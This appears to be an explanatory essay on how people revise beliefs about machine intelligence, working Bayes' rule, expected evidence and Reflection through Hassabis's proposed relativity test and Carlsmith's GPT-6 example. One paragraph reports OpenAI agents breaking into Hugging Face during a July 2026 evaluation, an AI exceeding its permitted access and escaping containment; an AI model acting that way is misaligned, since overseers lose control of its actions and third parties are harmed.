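# Revising views on AI intelligence as evidence arrives, and predicting one's own reaction to a test

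## What it means to revise a view about machine intelligence

People form views about how capable and intelligent artificial intelligence (AI) is, and they revise those views as machines do new things. Many also say in advance what would change their minds, by naming a task and saying that a machine able to do it would have to count as intelligent. Probability theory describes how people should revise their beliefs given such evidence, while psychologists study how people actually revise them and how well they predict their own revisions. A *hypothetical test* is a task that no AI has yet passed and that someone proposes as evidence about its intelligence.

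Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test. Engineers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity as curved space and time that Albert Einstein reached in 1915. Hassabis presented the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to HotNews' *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026). In October, Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported it alongside his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

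Asking what a reader would conclude if a system passed a test combines three questions: whether any system will pass, what the reader expects to conclude if one does, and what the reader ought to conclude. A *capability prediction* is a claim about whether or when AI will be able to do something, such as "no machine will derive general relativity before 2040". A *conditional judgement* is a claim about what it would show if AI did that thing, such as "a machine that derived it would be a real scientist". A person can be right about one and wrong about the other.

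The arguments over Hassabis's own proposal involve two kinds of disagreement, one about when AI will reach a capability and one about what that capability would show. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, adopts Hassabis's definition of AGI word for word but forecasts that nobody will build it this decade, while Hassabis now expects it within two to three years. Elon Musk disputed what passing the test would show. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he replied that Einstein was an extreme exception among human beings, so a pass would be a sign of superintelligence and not merely of AGI. Time will settle the disagreement with Marcus but may not settle the one with Musk.

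When a person says in advance what they would believe after a given result, they state a *planned update*. A columnist offers one in El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026): if a machine finds the theory unaided, people will have to put it on a very high pedestal, and its detractors will struggle to get it down. (The same column complains that people dropped chess, Go and the Turing test as marks of intelligence once machines had managed them, which is some reason to doubt the forecast.)

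A person's *actual update* is what they come to believe after seeing the result. The Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger went through something like one in early 2026. He took a problem about gluons, the particles that bind the atomic nucleus, to OpenAI, where neither he nor his former student expected a breakthrough. One model proposed an answer, and a second, internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. "Incredible," he said in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). For a moment he had felt he was working with a creative person, though he added that this was "all psychological". His capability prediction was wrong, and his remark about psychology suggests he had not settled what he ought to conclude from that.

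### Bayes' rule on the relativity test

A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they assign to it, from 0 to 1. *Updating* means changing a credence in response to evidence. Let H be the claim that the system has human-level scientific ability. Suppose a reader gives H a credence of 0.30 before the test, and thinks the system would pass with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. These numbers are invented for illustration.

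Bayes' rule, the theorem that links credences before and after a piece of evidence, gives the credence after a pass:

P(H | pass) = P(pass | H) × P(H) ÷ P(pass)

The upright bar means "given". P(pass) is the overall chance of a pass. The case where H is true contributes 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, and the case where H is false contributes 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07, for a total of 0.25. Dividing 0.18 by 0.25 gives 0.72, so a reader who sees a pass should raise their probability for H from 0.30 to 0.72.

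Among 1,000 systems about which the reader has the same information, the reader expects 300 to have the ability and 120 of those to fail the test. The reader expects the other 700 to lack the ability and 630 of those to fail. Of the 750 failures, 120 are systems with the ability, so the probability that a system has the ability after failing is 0.16. A failure changes the reader's view much less than a pass would, because the reader thought failure fairly likely even for a system with the ability.

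The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a pass it is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6, and for a failure it is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, a little under a half. A reader who uses odds instead of probabilities can update by multiplying the odds by this ratio. After a pass, multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 on H by 6 gives 18 to 7, which is again a probability of 0.72.

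This gives a conditional judgement an exact form. Calling a pass strong evidence means that its likelihood ratio is well above 1, and two people can agree on that ratio but end with very different credences. A sceptic who starts at 0.05 and accepts the same ratio of 6 ends at 0.24. This sceptic still thinks H improbable after the pass, without having miscalculated or rejected any evidence. It is fair to criticise someone for still not believing H after a pass only if their earlier credence and likelihood ratio together committed them to believing it.

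### Where the 0.6 and the 0.1 come from

*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that imagining the hypotheses is harder than multiplying the probabilities. To say how probable a result is if a claim is true, a person has to imagine in working detail a world where the claim is true, and then do the same for a world where it is false. Anyone can do this for a bent coin, but it is harder for a claim about "human-level scientific ability" because it isn't even clear which human to imagine.

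Musk's objection can be treated as a change to the probability that a human-level system passes the test. Almost none of the physicists working in 1911 found general relativity, so if "human-level" means the level of a competent physicist, 0.6 is far too high. If the probability is instead 0.02, and 0.001 for a system below that level, a pass raises the reader's credence that the system is human-level from 0.30 to about 0.90. A failure barely changes it, leaving it at 0.30 to two decimal places.

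The 0.1 depends on how a system without the ability might pass anyway. Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind thinks, in *LLMs can't jump*, that today's language models could not. He divides discovery into generalising from data, deducing consequences from premises, and leaping to new premises. He grants that a language model could plausibly do the deductions of general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions, but denies that it could make the leap to those assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains his argument that the data of the day gave little reason for such a leap, since the one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hidden planet. If Zahavy is right, 0.1 is too high for such systems, and the ratio for an honest pass would be greater than 6.

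However, a complete library up to 1911 would already contain the insight that Zahavy takes as his prime example of the leap. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907 and returned to it in a 1911 paper. A system that passed the test would still have had to work out formidable mathematics, but it would already have read part of the hardest step.

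A model can also pass a test undeservedly because of leakage, which is text from after the cutoff that slips into the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on English text from before 1931. The researchers filtered the text for anachronisms, but the model still had details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such knowledge can come from misdated documents or a modern editor's introduction to an old book. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from 54 billion tokens (word fragments) of old text, but say that removing every leak remains difficult. A leaked page on curved spacetime would be enough to spoil the relativity test. If the reader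 thinks leakage raises the chance of an undeserved pass from 0.1 to 0.4, the same pass raises the credence from 0.30 to only 0.39.

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the limits of AI in general. Machine transcription garbles old print, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional transcriptions learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text copied out by people. Simple cleaning raises the figure to 70%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 1913 model scored 27.9%, hardly better than guessing. Its failure to produce general relativity would be no surprise, and would be very weak evidence about what AI in general can do.

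Graders make mistakes as well. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere rechecked 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests, and found that the model had made a physics error in 12 of them, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The rest were marked wrong because of flawed questions, bad reference answers and faulty marking. Suppose poor data and poor marking together cut an able system's chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.2. A failure then lowers the reader's probability that the system is able from 0.30 to 0.28.

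Suppose the system also passes a second test by deriving special relativity from text that stops just before 1905. Likelihood ratios multiply only when the results are independent, both if H is true and if H is false, so multiplying the odds by 6 again, which would raise the credence to 0.94, could overstate the evidence. The essay on updating compares this to repeating a medical test on the same patient, where whatever caused a wrong result the first time will probably cause it again. Similarly, a leak that explains one pass may well explain both.

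### What people mean by "intelligent"

Scientific ability is at least specific enough to argue about, but people usually argue about whether a machine is "intelligent", and they mean different things by that word. A likelihood ratio applies to a particular claim, so the same result can have a large ratio for one meaning of "intelligent" and a ratio near 1 for another.

Some people use "intelligence" to mean performance on tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase that Deni Ellis Béchard discusses in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Money has depended on this wording. Under a contract that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, a panel of experts was to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The relativity test would be of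 little use to such a panel, because a system that knows nothing after 1911 could not do most modern jobs, even if it were very good at physics. If the reader gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for this meaning, a credence of 0.30 rises to 0.34.

Hassabis himself uses a different standard, generality. At Davos in January 2026, in the exchange that Marcus transcribes, he said AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have. It would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity and a new genre of art, and it would also need physical intelligence. By that definition, a system that passed his test would have met one requirement out of many. Hector Zenil of King's College London, interviewed for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), thinks intelligence lies in abstraction and prediction, and sees no clear boundary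 between AGI and superintelligence. His view helps explain how Musk and Hassabis could label the same test differently.

In an interview that CMSWire carried, Hassabis also called learning "synonymous with intelligence". His interviewer objected that current models do not keep learning after training. Passing the test would not answer that objection, since a model could derive general relativity and retain nothing from doing so. A pass would be mixed evidence on whether models can learn from little data. Very few observations pointed to general relativity, so a model that derived it would have inferred a lot from little evidence, but it would also have first read billions of words, far more than Einstein did.

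Understanding is harder to define. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a model to predict the paths of planets, then tested whether it had learned the law behind them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* concludes that AI can predict the sunrise without being able to explain it. If a run ended with the right equations, someone who takes intelligence to mean understanding would count that as a first step, then check whether the system could apply them to new problems.

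Others care most about whether AI can choose the question. Thomas Wolf thinks science needs an AI like the B student who notices what everyone else missed more than one like the A+ student who has every answer. In November 2026 Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reported that an OpenAI model had solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. The physicist Suvrat Raju said in the report that current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to pick a question worth asking. He can accept all 49 solutions without changing his opinion. The relativity test might not change it much either if the examiners start by telling the system to rethink gravity.

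Forecasts are ambiguous in the same way, because a date for AGI depends on what the forecaster means by the term. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. In October he said two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. His October definition of AGI was the one he had given at Davos, the full range of human cognitive abilities, so his prediction about capabilities had changed. If he had relaxed the definition without saying so, the dates would also have moved closer.

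## What a consistent person can predict about their own future beliefs

The reader of the relativity test has a credence of 0.30 in H, and plans to move to 0.72 after a pass or 0.16 after a failure. The reader also gives a pass a probability of 0.25. These numbers fit together:

0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30

If the reader averages the two later credences, weighting each by its probability, the result is the credence they hold already. The same is true of any consistent set of numbers. The system must either pass or fail, so the probability of H is the probability that H is true and the system passes, plus the probability that H is true and it fails:

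P(H) = P(H | pass) × P(pass) + P(H | fail) × P(fail)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). It implies that nobody should expect a test to make them more confident on average, however they design it. A pass would raise the reader's credence by 0.42 and a failure would lower it by 0.14, but the reader thinks failure is three times as likely, so the expected change is zero.

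People break the rule when they count every result in favour of the same conclusion. Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, and they took a good life as proof too, because they thought witches pretended to be good. A critic of AI can make the same mistake. Suppose the critic gives H a credence of 0.30 and says that a failure would lower it to 0.16, and that a pass would lower it to 0.25 by showing how much the system had memorised. Both figures are below 0.30, so no weighted average of them can equal it. Either the critic's present credence is too high, or one of the two results should raise it. An enthusiast makes the opposite mistake if a pass would persuade them but a failure would not change their view.

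### Predicting the direction

A consistent person can sometimes predict which way their credence will probably move, because only the average movement has to be zero. For example, the reader of the relativity test thinks there is a 75% chance of ending up less convinced of H than they are now.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, corrects the misreading in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He imagines someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. This person should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise to 1. They can't raise it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0, so their expected future credence is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, which is still 0.99.

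Carlsmith adds that people should usually expect to move towards what they already think is true. In the relativity test, for example, the reader's credence after the test will average 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.16, or about 0.50, if H is true. If H is false, it will average 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.16, or about 0.22. So people who rightly doubt that machines are intelligent will, on average, become more doubtful. A sceptic who becomes a little more impressed with every new model for years has some reason to think that their early credences were too low.

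There are exceptions, and Carlsmith takes one from Katja Grace, an AI researcher. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign after one mile that reads "No waterfall". If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their credence in dying is therefore 8%. But they are 80% sure they will pass no sign, which would raise that credence to 10%. They can consistently expect both to survive and to become more worried.

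The example works because nothing upstream reveals the size of the waterfall. A sceptic about machine intelligence could be in the same position. They might think that AI will probably keep improving, that this gives it a small chance of becoming really intelligent, and that nobody will be able to tell until late. Each year without a slowdown should then raise their credence a little. But this reasoning justifies only small rises. The person in the boat can go from 8% to 10% when no sign appears, but if they jump to 50%, they are reacting to something they had left out of their earlier credences.

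### How far a credence can grow

The averaging rule also limits how likely a credence is to grow by a large factor. Let p be the credence today, and q the probability that it will reach k times p. Even if the credence fell to zero in every other case, the later credences would average at least q × k × p. That average must equal p, so q is at most 1/k. For example, a credence has at most a 1-in-2 chance of doubling and at most a 1-in-10 chance of growing tenfold.

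The limit applies to the whole future, not only to one date. Suppose the person stops revising when their credence first reaches k times p. The averaging rule holds at every step up to then, so it also holds for the credence at which they stop, and the same argument applies.

The reader of the relativity test would move from a credence of 0.30 to 0.72 if the test were passed. Since 0.72 is 2.4 times 0.30, the chance of this can be at most about 0.42. The reader puts it at 0.25, which is below the limit because a failure would leave the credence at 0.16 rather than zero. Suppose someone else gives H a credence of 0.01 but sees a 20% chance of one day being at 0.10. Those cases alone contribute 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.02, to the average of their possible future credences, so their current credence should already be at least 0.02.

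Very small credences are the most exposed. Carlsmith discusses a philosopher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. To reach even 1%, that number would have to grow 50,000-fold, so its holder should have been almost certain that nothing would ever make him 1% worried. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe face the same limit from the other side: someone at 99.99% should think it less than 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%. (The philosopher also doubted that estimating the risk made methodological sense. The limit has no force against a person who doesn't hold a number at all.)

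A related limit ties capability predictions to conditional judgements. The probability that H is true and the system passes can't be greater than the probability that H is true, so

P(H | pass) ≤ P(H) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose a person is 80% sure that some model will derive general relativity by 2030, and 5% sure that AI will have human-level scientific ability by then. If a model succeeds, the second figure can rise to 6.25% at most. So people can't consistently say that a machine will of course do it and that they will have to rethink everything when it does, unless their current view is already close to the one they would adopt.

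The averaging rule also makes repeated swings improbable. Carlsmith reports that his level of concern varies from day to day, and many people's opinion of chatbots rises with each impressive demonstration and falls with each blunder. A credence of 0.20 has at most a 2-in-3 chance of reaching 0.30. It then has at most a 7-in-8 chance of falling back to 0.20, because that fall raises the credence that the claim is false from 0.70 to 0.80. The probability of ten such rises and falls in a row is therefore below half a percent. A person who expects to swing like this is probably not responding to evidence alone. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only some of their evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days.

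### Carlsmith's GPT-6 example

Carlsmith published his essay in May 2023, when OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4, but his main example is about GPT-6. He was writing about the risk that AI with the wrong goals destroys humanity ("doom"), but the reasoning applies to any claim that becomes more probable as AI becomes more capable.

Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and their credence in doom will be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence today should then be 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 42%. But with GPT-6 still years away, the possibility may not feel real to them. If they guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would put their credence at only 20%, they will arrive at 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 18%.

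The person who says 18% can check their numbers against the averaging rule and find nothing wrong, because 18% is the average of their planned updates. Their mistake is in the planned update. They plan to be at 20% when they see the model, but they will be at 50%.

Carlsmith shows how this could cost them money. A bookmaker offers to buy a ticket from them for $30 that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. The person expects to value the ticket at $20 by then, so they agree. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

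A bookmaker who knew the person's habits could make the loss certain. After buying the ticket for $30, the bookmaker sells it back for $45, which the person now thinks is a bargain, and so makes $15 whether or not doom follows. The bookmaker also arranges a side bet in which the person wins $2 if GPT-6 is scary smart and loses $8 if it isn't, which is fair for someone who is 80% sure it will be. The person ends up $13 poorer if GPT-6 is scary smart and $8 poorer if it isn't. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. Nobody could easily collect on a bet about the end of the world, as Carlsmith recognises, but the same trades would work for a ticket on whether a panel will declare a system intelligent.

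Carlsmith found this kind of gap in his own numbers. In a 2021 report, he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5% and the probability that anyone would have built the relevant kind of advanced, independent AI by then at 65%. The catastrophe depends on the AI, so his probability of doom given such AI was 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 8%. In effect, he was planning to feel 92% sure that all would be well when he saw machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion. But when he imagined seeing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By the 1-in-k limit, he should have thought in 2021 that this had less than a 50% chance of ever happening, and he doubts that the evidence from the months in between was strong enough to explain it.

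### Good's device of imaginary results

The statistician I. J. Good described a general method of this kind, which he called the *device of imaginary results*, in his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). The method uses Bayes' rule in reverse, to work out an earlier credence from a later one. A person imagines a result, asks what they would believe if they saw it, and calculates what credence they must hold today for that belief to be the right response.

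The method is most useful for credences that are too small to judge directly. Few people could say whether they give telepathy a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion, but they can imagine a subject who correctly names six random digits that someone else is thinking of, with no possibility of trickery. A guesser would succeed one time in a million, and a perfect telepath every time. Anyone who would then consider telepathy as likely as not must already give it odds of about one to a million.

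The device also works on the relativity test. Suppose someone gives H a credence of 0.01, accepts that a pass has a likelihood ratio of 6, and imagines a pass and finds their credence would be 0.50. A credence of 0.50 is even odds, and dividing those by 6 gives odds of 1 to 6 today, a credence of about 0.14. To get from 0.01 to 0.50, they would need a likelihood ratio of 99. So they have to give up the 0.01, the ratio of 6 or the imagined reaction, and the calculation doesn't show which.

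An imagined reaction can also be hard to interpret. A person who pictures a pass and feels unmoved may have a very low credence in H, or may suspect that modern physics leaked into the training data. To find out which, they have to imagine the pass again with leakage ruled out.

Carlsmith's case against his own 5% has the same form as Good's device, with meeting the machines as the imaginary result.

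### After GPT-6

OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model by September 2026. Neither Carlsmith nor anyone else appears to have published a comparison of his reaction to it with his essay. His estimate of the risk from AI had risen well before the release. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), which explains his move to the company that makes Claude, he puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits. That fits his advice to worry in advance, but it doesn't show whether GPT-6 worried him further.

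The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) traces that September's surge in public worry about AI to a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the surge as a reaction to GPT-6. Coxon thought people responded to his post because they had seen AI cyberattacks over the previous months.

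A personal essay, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), describes a reaction close to the one Carlsmith predicted, although an incident set it off rather than a new model. The writer works for an AI safety organisation and had put the chance of doom at 5 to 15%, while privately finding the extreme scenarios hard to believe. She had scoffed at the idea that an AI might decide to escape during a laboratory evaluation. Then in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. She now thinks that a serious loss of control is the default path. Some of this change was reasonable, since something she had thought ridiculous had happened. But she could have made part of it earlier, since she says that much of it had already been obvious to others and that the vividness of the incident removed an emotional buffer.

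Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar complaint about forecasts of AI progress. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research, and many people sharply shortened their estimates of the time until superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks many of them were catching up because they had failed to update earlier. He asks what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. In *AI #194* (2026) he adds that people have updated too much, and that catching up explains only part of the change. He may be right on both counts, but to show that a particular person updated late, he would need to know what probability they had given to a report like METR's, and few people write that down.

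*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) gives an estimate about five times the 3.38% its author had published about a year before. A consistent person should have thought a rise that large at most 20% likely. The author explains that new evidence caused little of it. A model built from eleven separate claims gave 37.5% the first time and 42.2% the second. The first time, the author reduced the result more than tenfold to allow for other considerations, such as the low estimates of expert forecasters. The second time, the author decided that most of this reduction had been an error. With the old reductions left in place, the new evidence would have raised the estimate to only about 4%.

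The averaging rule applies only to a person who has already worked out everything that follows from what they know, so that only new evidence can change their beliefs. Real people also change their minds by thinking. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10^50, then think for a second and change it to one in 10^40. It would be silly to accuse them of receiving evidence that they had thought almost impossible. He advises people who find that an old estimate was much too low to say "oops" and adopt the better number, without moving it closer to the old one for the sake of consistency.

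### Van Fraassen's Reflection principle

The averaging rule is strictly about conditional probabilities, not future beliefs. A reader of the relativity test can use it to predict their own future beliefs only if they will actually revise them as planned after a pass or a failure.

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, proposed a principle about future beliefs themselves in his paper "Belief and the Will" (1984). He called it *Reflection*:

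P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r

If a person supposes that they will later have credence r in a hypothesis H, their current credence in H under that supposition should also be r. If they follow this rule for every value of r, their current credence in H will equal the average of the credences they might later have, weighted by how likely they think each one is. This is true however they come to have those later credences.

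Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book like the one above. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) explains that he also connected it to the view that people who state a credence are making a commitment rather than describing their own minds. On that view, someone who says "I am 30% sure, but once I have looked into it I expect to be 60% sure" is like someone who makes a promise and adds that they don't expect to keep it.

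Other philosophers soon found counterexamples. In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone about to take it knows that in an hour they will be 99% confident that they can fly, but they would be foolish to adopt that confidence now. The same year, William Talbott pointed to ordinary forgetting. Someone who has just eaten spaghetti is certain of it, but knows that in a year they will have only a vague idea of what they ate that evening. Carlsmith's example is a person with a phobia of flying who can foresee that once on board they will think a crash much more likely than they do now.

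Christensen also questioned the Dutch book argument. If a husband and wife disagree about a probability, each can accept a bet that looks fair to them, and together they can lose money to the same bookmaker whatever happens. We wouldn't conclude from this that either of them is irrational. The same might be true of a person who disagrees with their later self, and disagreeing is sensible if the later self will be drugged.

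In 2003 Frank Arntzenius described a case in which a person reasons well throughout and remembers everything correctly. A traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads, and by the sea if it lands tails. The guardians of the city replace any memory of the sea route with a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who comes by the mountains is certain along the way that the coin landed heads. On arrival they still have their true memory, but they would remember the mountains whichever route they had taken, so their credence in heads drops to a half. They could predict this drop while they were in the mountains, and they were still right to be certain there.

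Van Fraassen (1995) replies to the earlier critics by comparing their examples to Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would rob him of his judgement and had his crew tie him to the mast. Without relying on Dutch books, he defends the more general principle that a person's present opinion should lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold. This principle alone does not deal with the drug example, because if the drug is sure to work, every opinion in that range is deluded, so the principle also needs some limit on which changes of mind count. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads van Fraassen's original version as a principle about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general.

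Rachael Briggs argued in 2009 that Reflection holds for people who are sure they will update correctly on true evidence and who know their own credences, and that everyone else should correct for the distortion they expect. Briggs also argued that a person who breaks Reflection because they doubt their future judgement isn't incoherent, even if a bookmaker could profit from the doubt.

### When to trust a later self

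If a person's planned and actual updates differ, consistency requires them to change something, but it doesn't determine what. The person who says 18% and would react at 50% can raise today's number to 42%, or keep the 18% and resolve to distrust the reaction when it comes, as the nervous flyer should.

Carlsmith calls the choice between his present and future views a matter of judgement, and says he tends to side with his future self, who will have more data. He also trusts that self to understand what events mean, because he will be closer to them. A journalist may have the right number of casualties, he writes, but a soldier on the ground knows what a casualty is. If his future self sees advanced AI and feels calmer than expected, he wants to give that reaction the same weight as he would if he felt more worried.

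The appeal to data is weaker than it looks in his own example. The person was already 80% sure that GPT-6 would be scary smart. Given the limit on how far a single result can move a credence, learning that it is scary smart can raise a credence of 18% to 22.5% at most. The real model would reveal more than the label "scary smart" does, but by the person's own numbers those details should leave them at 20% on average. The rest of the jump to 50% has to come from taking the old data more seriously rather than from having more data, so the case for the jump depends on the claim about closeness.

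Seeing evidence first-hand can mislead as well as inform. In April 2023 Carlsmith opened a paper in which researchers had put 25 AI agents into a small simulated town, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. A friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming, and he had agreed, so he concludes that his gut feeling should have changed sooner. But he also wonders whether the simulated town differed much from older video games, apart from being cute and human-like. If those qualities were what affected him, his gut feeling should not have changed at all.

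The same doubt applies to his warning about AI systems that have charming human avatars or argue well for their own sentience. He says people who expect such systems to convince them should update now. That is good advice if the charm is evidence of sentience. But if developers can make any system equally charming, the charm is not evidence of sentience, and the right plan is to ignore it when it arrives.

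A person's prediction of their own reaction also depends on how far ahead they look. Carlsmith notes that people get used to things quickly, and that a feared machine can seem harmless once it exists in the same world as their old socks and back pain. Someone may react very differently to a new model on the first evening than a month later. Strominger's impression of a creative partner, for example, lasted only a moment.

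One way to decide is to treat the foreseen reaction as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose the reader with a credence of 0.30 in H expects to feel 90% sure after an evening's conversation with the system. They should ask how probable that feeling is if H is true and if H is false. If the answers are 0.9 and 0.8, because the system is fluent enough to impress almost anyone, the ratio is only 1.125, and the reader's credence should rise to only about 0.33, however sure they feel. If the answers are 0.9 and 0.04, the feeling justifies a credence of about 0.91.

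## When new information justifies departing from a stated plan

The reader of the relativity test plans to raise their credence in H from 0.30 to 0.72 after a pass. That is the right number for someone who learns only that the system passed, but a real reader would also learn which company ran the test and how many attempts it made, and could probably look at the derivation. Any of this could justifiably move their credence far from 0.72.

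A person's *total evidence* is everything they know that bears on a claim, including how a machine passed a test. In *On the application of inductive logic* (1947), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap required people to use all of their evidence when they apply inductive logic to real cases. Patrick Suppes describes what goes wrong otherwise in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*. Suppose Jones is between 50 and 60, and people of that age have a certain probability of living another fifteen years. Jones is also between 55 and 65, and people of that age have a lower probability. Both figures seem to give Jones's chances, but they can't both be right. The usual answer is that neither uses everything we know about Jones, since the two ranges together put him between 55 and 60.

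### A leak in the training data

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that physics from after 1911 leaked into the training data, whether or not H is true. With a leak, the system passes with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.8 if H is false, because it can copy much of the answer. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

The reader already thinks that a system passes with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. Those figures are averages over systems with and without a leak, so they determine the chance of a pass without one. If H is true:

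0.6 = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × P(pass | H, no leak)

The unknown probability is therefore 0.51 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.57. If H is false, the same calculation gives 0.02 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.02. Among 1,000 systems, the reader should expect these results:

| | Systems | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Has the ability, no leak | 270 | 153 |
| Has the ability, leak | 30 | 27 |
| Lacks the ability, no leak | 630 | 14 |
| Lacks the ability, leak | 70 | 56 |

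Systems with the ability account for 180 of the 250 passes, which is the planned 0.72. But they account for 153 of the 167 passes without a leak, or about 0.92, and only 27 of the 83 passes with one, or about 0.33. The plan was an average of the two:

(167 ÷ 250) × 0.916 + (83 ÷ 250) × 0.325 = 0.72

If a reader announces 0.72 in advance and someone then finds a modern textbook in the training data, dropping to 0.33 is consistent, and staying at 0.72 would be a mistake.

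The leak isn't evidence against H by itself, since the reader thinks a leak is equally likely whether or not H is true. If they had heard about it before the test, their credence would have stayed at 0.30. It matters after a pass because it gives another explanation for the pass. A pass also raises the probability of a leak from 10% to 33%, so the reader has more reason to look for one.

By the same numbers, a reader who learns there was no leak should raise their estimate from 0.72 to 0.92. A sceptic who says a leak would ruin the result can't stay at 0.72 after learning there was none, because 0.72 already allows for the chance of a leak. In practice, an audit may miss a leak. If it would find 70% of leaks and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit after a pass should raise the estimate only to 0.84.

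Other details can matter as much. Suppose the company made ten attempts and tells the public only that at least one succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a system without the ability would have had a 65% chance of passing at least once, while a system with it would almost certainly have done so. The announcement then justifies a credence of only 0.40.

### Why free evidence is worth using

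The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 what justifies the requirement to use all the evidence. On the view he was criticising, a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some body of evidence. H has probability 0.72 given a pass, and 0.33 given a pass with a leak. Both statements are true, and logic alone doesn't determine which to act on. Carnap accepted something like this, since he placed the requirement in the methodology of induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*.

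In 1967, I. J. Good argued that people who use more evidence can expect to make better decisions. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out his argument step by step.

Suppose a foundation must decide whether to give a system that has passed the relativity test its own research programme. Going ahead would earn the foundation $10 million if H is true and cost it $20 million if H is false. With a credence of 0.72, it expects to gain 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 20, or $1.6 million, so it should go ahead. Now suppose it can first find out for free whether there was a leak. If there wasn't, it goes ahead and expects to gain about $7.5 million. If there was, it would lose about $10.2 million on average by going ahead, so it declines and loses nothing. The chance of no leak is 0.668, so before it looks, the foundation expects to gain $5 million, which is $3.4 million more than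 if it decided without looking.

The general proof has the same form. Let f(j, k) be the amount that action j contributes to the expected gain through the cases where the finding is k. A person who looks first can choose the best action for each finding, but a person who doesn't look has to choose one action for all of them. So:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

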